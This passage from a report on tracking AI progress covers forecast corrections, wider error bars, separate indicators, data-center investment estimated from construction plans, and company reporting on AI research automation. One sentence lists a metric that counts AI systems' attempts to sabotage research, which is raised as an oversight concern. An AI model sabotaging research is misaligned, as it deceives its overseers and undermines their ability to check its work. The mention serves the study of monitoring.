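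Corrections based on past errors can make forecasts worse. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated a break after which errors stopped persisting from one period to the next. The corrections reduced the average squared error by about a quarter over the whole sample, but increased it by 11% to 21% after the break.

These tests all use economic or simulated data, and none of the AI trackers described earlier uses intercept correction. But Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview show how much an estimate can depend on a few recent models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports what happens to the trend in Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index when the break falls at different models:

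| Assumed break | Pace before (points a year) | Pace after (points a year) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April 2026. Anthropic's best model would have reached about 201 by November 9 at the faster rate and about 178 at the slower one. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, at 174. The two versions of the index are not exactly comparable, but a forecast based on the two months after Opus 4.6 would have been far too high.

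### Wider intervals for the newest period

When the data can't show whether the pace has changed, a tracker's error bars can at least include that uncertainty. In the ten-series example, suppose the late series could be growing at anything from 0 to 20 points a year. Over the six missing months they could have gained between 0 and 10 points, which would add between 0 and 6 points to the whole index. The trend imputation uses the middle of that range, so the newest figure needs an extra margin of 3 points either way. The margin shrinks to zero for dates six months back, where the data are complete.

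Forecast intervals from standard models are often too narrow just after a break. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested forecasts for four regions between July 2020 and January 2021. When a model treated the break as instantaneous, its intervals were systematically too narrow because the real change was gradual.

Disagreement among forecasters may also show when to widen the interval. In Stevanović's data on 2021, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of professional inflation forecasts grew from 1.4 points in February to 2.3 in August, but it widened only when inflation was already surging.

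Wider intervals reduce the risk that a reader will take the old pace as confirmed, but they don't reveal a change any sooner, and readers may stop paying attention to them if they are always wide.

### Showing indicators separately

Averaging can hide a break in a single series. Suppose one of the ten series doubles its pace from 10 to 20 points a year while the other nine stay at 10. The average rises only to 11. If each series' measured pace has a standard error of 6 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.9, so a one-point rise can't be told apart from noise. The series that changed is up by 10 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which is close to detectable.

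Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals. They group indicators into five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities that matter for national security. AI trackers already offer some separate measures. Capability indexes and pretraining loss show why combining measures helps, since each missed a change of pace that appeared in the other.

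Testing each series separately produces more false alarms. If an analyst tests ten independent series at the usual 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each at 0.5% brings that chance back to 5%. But a series must then be 2.8 standard errors from its old pace to count as changed, instead of 2, so detection in the earlier example with monthly releases takes six months instead of five.

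The Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker has the same problem. Its threshold is the 80th percentile, so two or three of its twelve series should exceed it by chance even if nothing has changed.

One solution is to watch fewer series and choose them better. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for doing this. Experts from several fields list milestones on the way to a major change, such as overcoming a limitation of current AI methods. They then draw a diagram of which milestones make others possible. The milestones that many others depend on become the early warning signs, or "canaries". Progress on these should show up before its effects do, but the method relies on experts' judgment, and Cremer and Whittlestone call it a prototype.

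Sarma and colleagues also warn against using indicators to automatically trigger responses agreed in advance. They think indicators are more useful for regular assessment. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically.

### Counting plans before spending

Another approach is to measure something that happens earlier. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, estimates US data center spending from announced construction plans. The goal was to date a change of pace before it appeared in official statistics. A regime-switching model, by contrast, needs enough data from after a change to detect it.

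The method has four steps:

1. List every US data center that is in planning or under construction, with its expected cost. The data come from Dodge Construction Network, a company whose records the Census Bureau also uses.
2. Decide at random which planned projects to drop, with a 33% chance for each, the historical rate at which developers abandoned them.
3. Assume that the remaining projects start about 11 months after entering planning, and spread each one's cost evenly over its construction time.
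4. Add up the spending for each month, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

For example, if a developer announces a $1 billion data center in January 2026, construction would start in about December and take about 19 months, at a cost of $53 million a month. There is a one-in-three chance that the developer drops the project, so it adds an average of $35 million a month to the estimate.

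Investment plans rose well before spending did. New plans averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022 and rose sharply in late 2023, when investment was still about $10 billion a year. New plans reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues used the plans on record in September 2025 to estimate that investment would rise from an annual rate of $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The 5th-to-95th percentile range for the last figure was $240–450 billion.

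The estimates matched the official record into 2025, but part of that record is an estimate. Official statistics don't separate computers for data centers from other business computers, so Brandsaas and colleagues fitted a trend to all computer spending from 2015 to 2022. They counted any spending above that trend as data center equipment in a series they label "imputed". If businesses had bought unusually many laptops, the series would have included them too.

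Plans can also give early notice of a slowdown. If new plans fell to a quarter of their recent pace, investment at the end of 2027 would still be about $360 billion a year, because developers would be working through earlier plans. Someone who watched only spending would notice the drop much later.

The method is less reliable if developers start cancelling more of their announced plans. The yearly abandonment rate has ranged from about 20% to 45%, and at 45% the average estimate would be 18% lower. The rate might well rise if companies lost confidence in the returns from AI, but the simulation would keep applying the old rate until the cancellations showed up in the records. It would therefore still be filling a gap with a past trend, though for one parameter instead of the whole series. A few giant projects, such as Stargate, also have a large effect on the total.

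Beyond about a year, the method requires an assumption about how many new plans will arrive. Estimates for the end of 2027 range from $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on that assumption.

### Reporting from inside AI companies

Public measures of capability can't show a change before a company releases a model. Several groups therefore want companies to report directly on how much AI is speeding up their own research.

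Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI systems largely do themselves, which they consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. If the share passes 50%, they suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress. A company may not want to report this share if its competitors don't, so the researchers suggest a voluntary industry-wide commitment or an agreement that the government helps to arrange.

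*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed seven signs to watch inside companies. They rated two as both easy to collect and especially valuable: measurements of research progress, such as how much computing a company needs to reach a fixed training loss, and researchers' own impressions. They also rated the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one as easy to report.

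*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail, with 14 metrics that Clark summarized for a wider audience in *Import AI 448*. Four of them, such as a count of AI systems' attempts to sabotage research, mostly concern whether people can still check what AI systems do. The table shows eight that could help reveal a change in the pace or the automation of research, with the ratings Chan and colleagues gave them.

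| Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff surveys on productivity gains | High | Low |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
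| How a company divides its computing power between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | High |

For example, a company that moves computing power from serving customers to running its own AI agents is probably automating more of its research. If the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing power, that could mean the same, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company is training larger models.

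Many of these metrics are themselves lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they record automation that has already happened. A small change in them can also accompany a large change of pace. Suppose AI does 90% of the research work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research then goes 10 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI's share rises to 95%, research goes 20 times as fast, so a five-point rise in automation doubles the pace.

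Companies already report some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's (2026) commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Public trackers had no data on the unreleased model. But Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15, so the information was about a month old when it was published.

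### Trade secrets, gaming and rival interpretations

The main objection to company reporting is that the data are commercially valuable. How a company uses AI in its research may be part of its advantage over competitors, and in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power their largest training runs used. Toner and colleagues suggest that detailed reports go to the government and general ones to the public. They also warn that strict legal requirements might make companies more guarded in the informal conversations they now have with officials.

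Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect individual companies but could hide a sudden change at one of them. If three companies of equal size each use 20% of their computing power for internal AI agents and one doubles its share to 40%, the industry figure rises only to 27%.

A second option is to let an outside reviewer see the private data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This allows a better check than public data do, but readers still have to trust a reviewer whose evidence they can't see.

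Companies could also game the figures, in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share data selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Outside organizations could run the staff surveys, using the same questions at every company, which would make the answers harder to manipulate and easier to compare.

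Even accurate data may not settle the dispute about where AI research is heading. Toner and colleagues found that one camp at the workshop expected rapid progress to extremely advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off. Each could explain away evidence for the other's view. If AI takes over more research tasks, the first camp sees the start of a feedback loop, while the second says these are the easy tasks and progress will stall at the hard ones. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, the second camp sees a basic limitation, while the first blames poor software tools.

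This seriously limits the data's use for predicting a future acceleration. It matters less for a tracker, which only has to show whether the pace has already changed. Both camps could agree that a company's training methods improved twice as fast this year as last year and still disagree about next year.

Governments would also have to decide which indicator values call for action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported figures on staff productivity and AI's role in development, but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits.

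### How the corrections compare

The table sets out how much delay each correction could remove, using the examples above and the delays in the recent changes of pace.

| Correction | Delay it removes | Risk of false alarms | Tried on AI trackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking estimates and keeping vintages | None directly, but readers can remove the effect of filled values themselves | Very low | Partly |
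| Filling gaps with current data | The part caused by trend imputation (two of seven months in the ten-series example), if the missing series move with the measured ones | High if only the measured series changed | Yes, in Epoch AI's index |
| Intercept correction and shorter data windows | Much of a forecast's lag once one figure from after the change is in | High, because one fluke can set it off | No, only in economics and simulations |
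| Borrowing errors from a past episode | Potentially all of it, even before the change shows in the data | High if the forecaster picks the wrong episode | No, only in economics |
| Wider intervals for the newest period | None | Lower than without it | Partly |
| Showing indicators separately | The part caused by averaging | Rises with the number of series: 40% for ten tests at the 5% level | Yes |
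| Counting announced plans | About 11 months between plan and construction, plus the wait for official data | Moderate, since developers abandon a third of plans | Yes, for data centers |
| Reporting by companies | The wait for a release or disclosure, which was nine months for OpenAI's loss | Moderate, because companies may report selectively | Only through voluntary reports |
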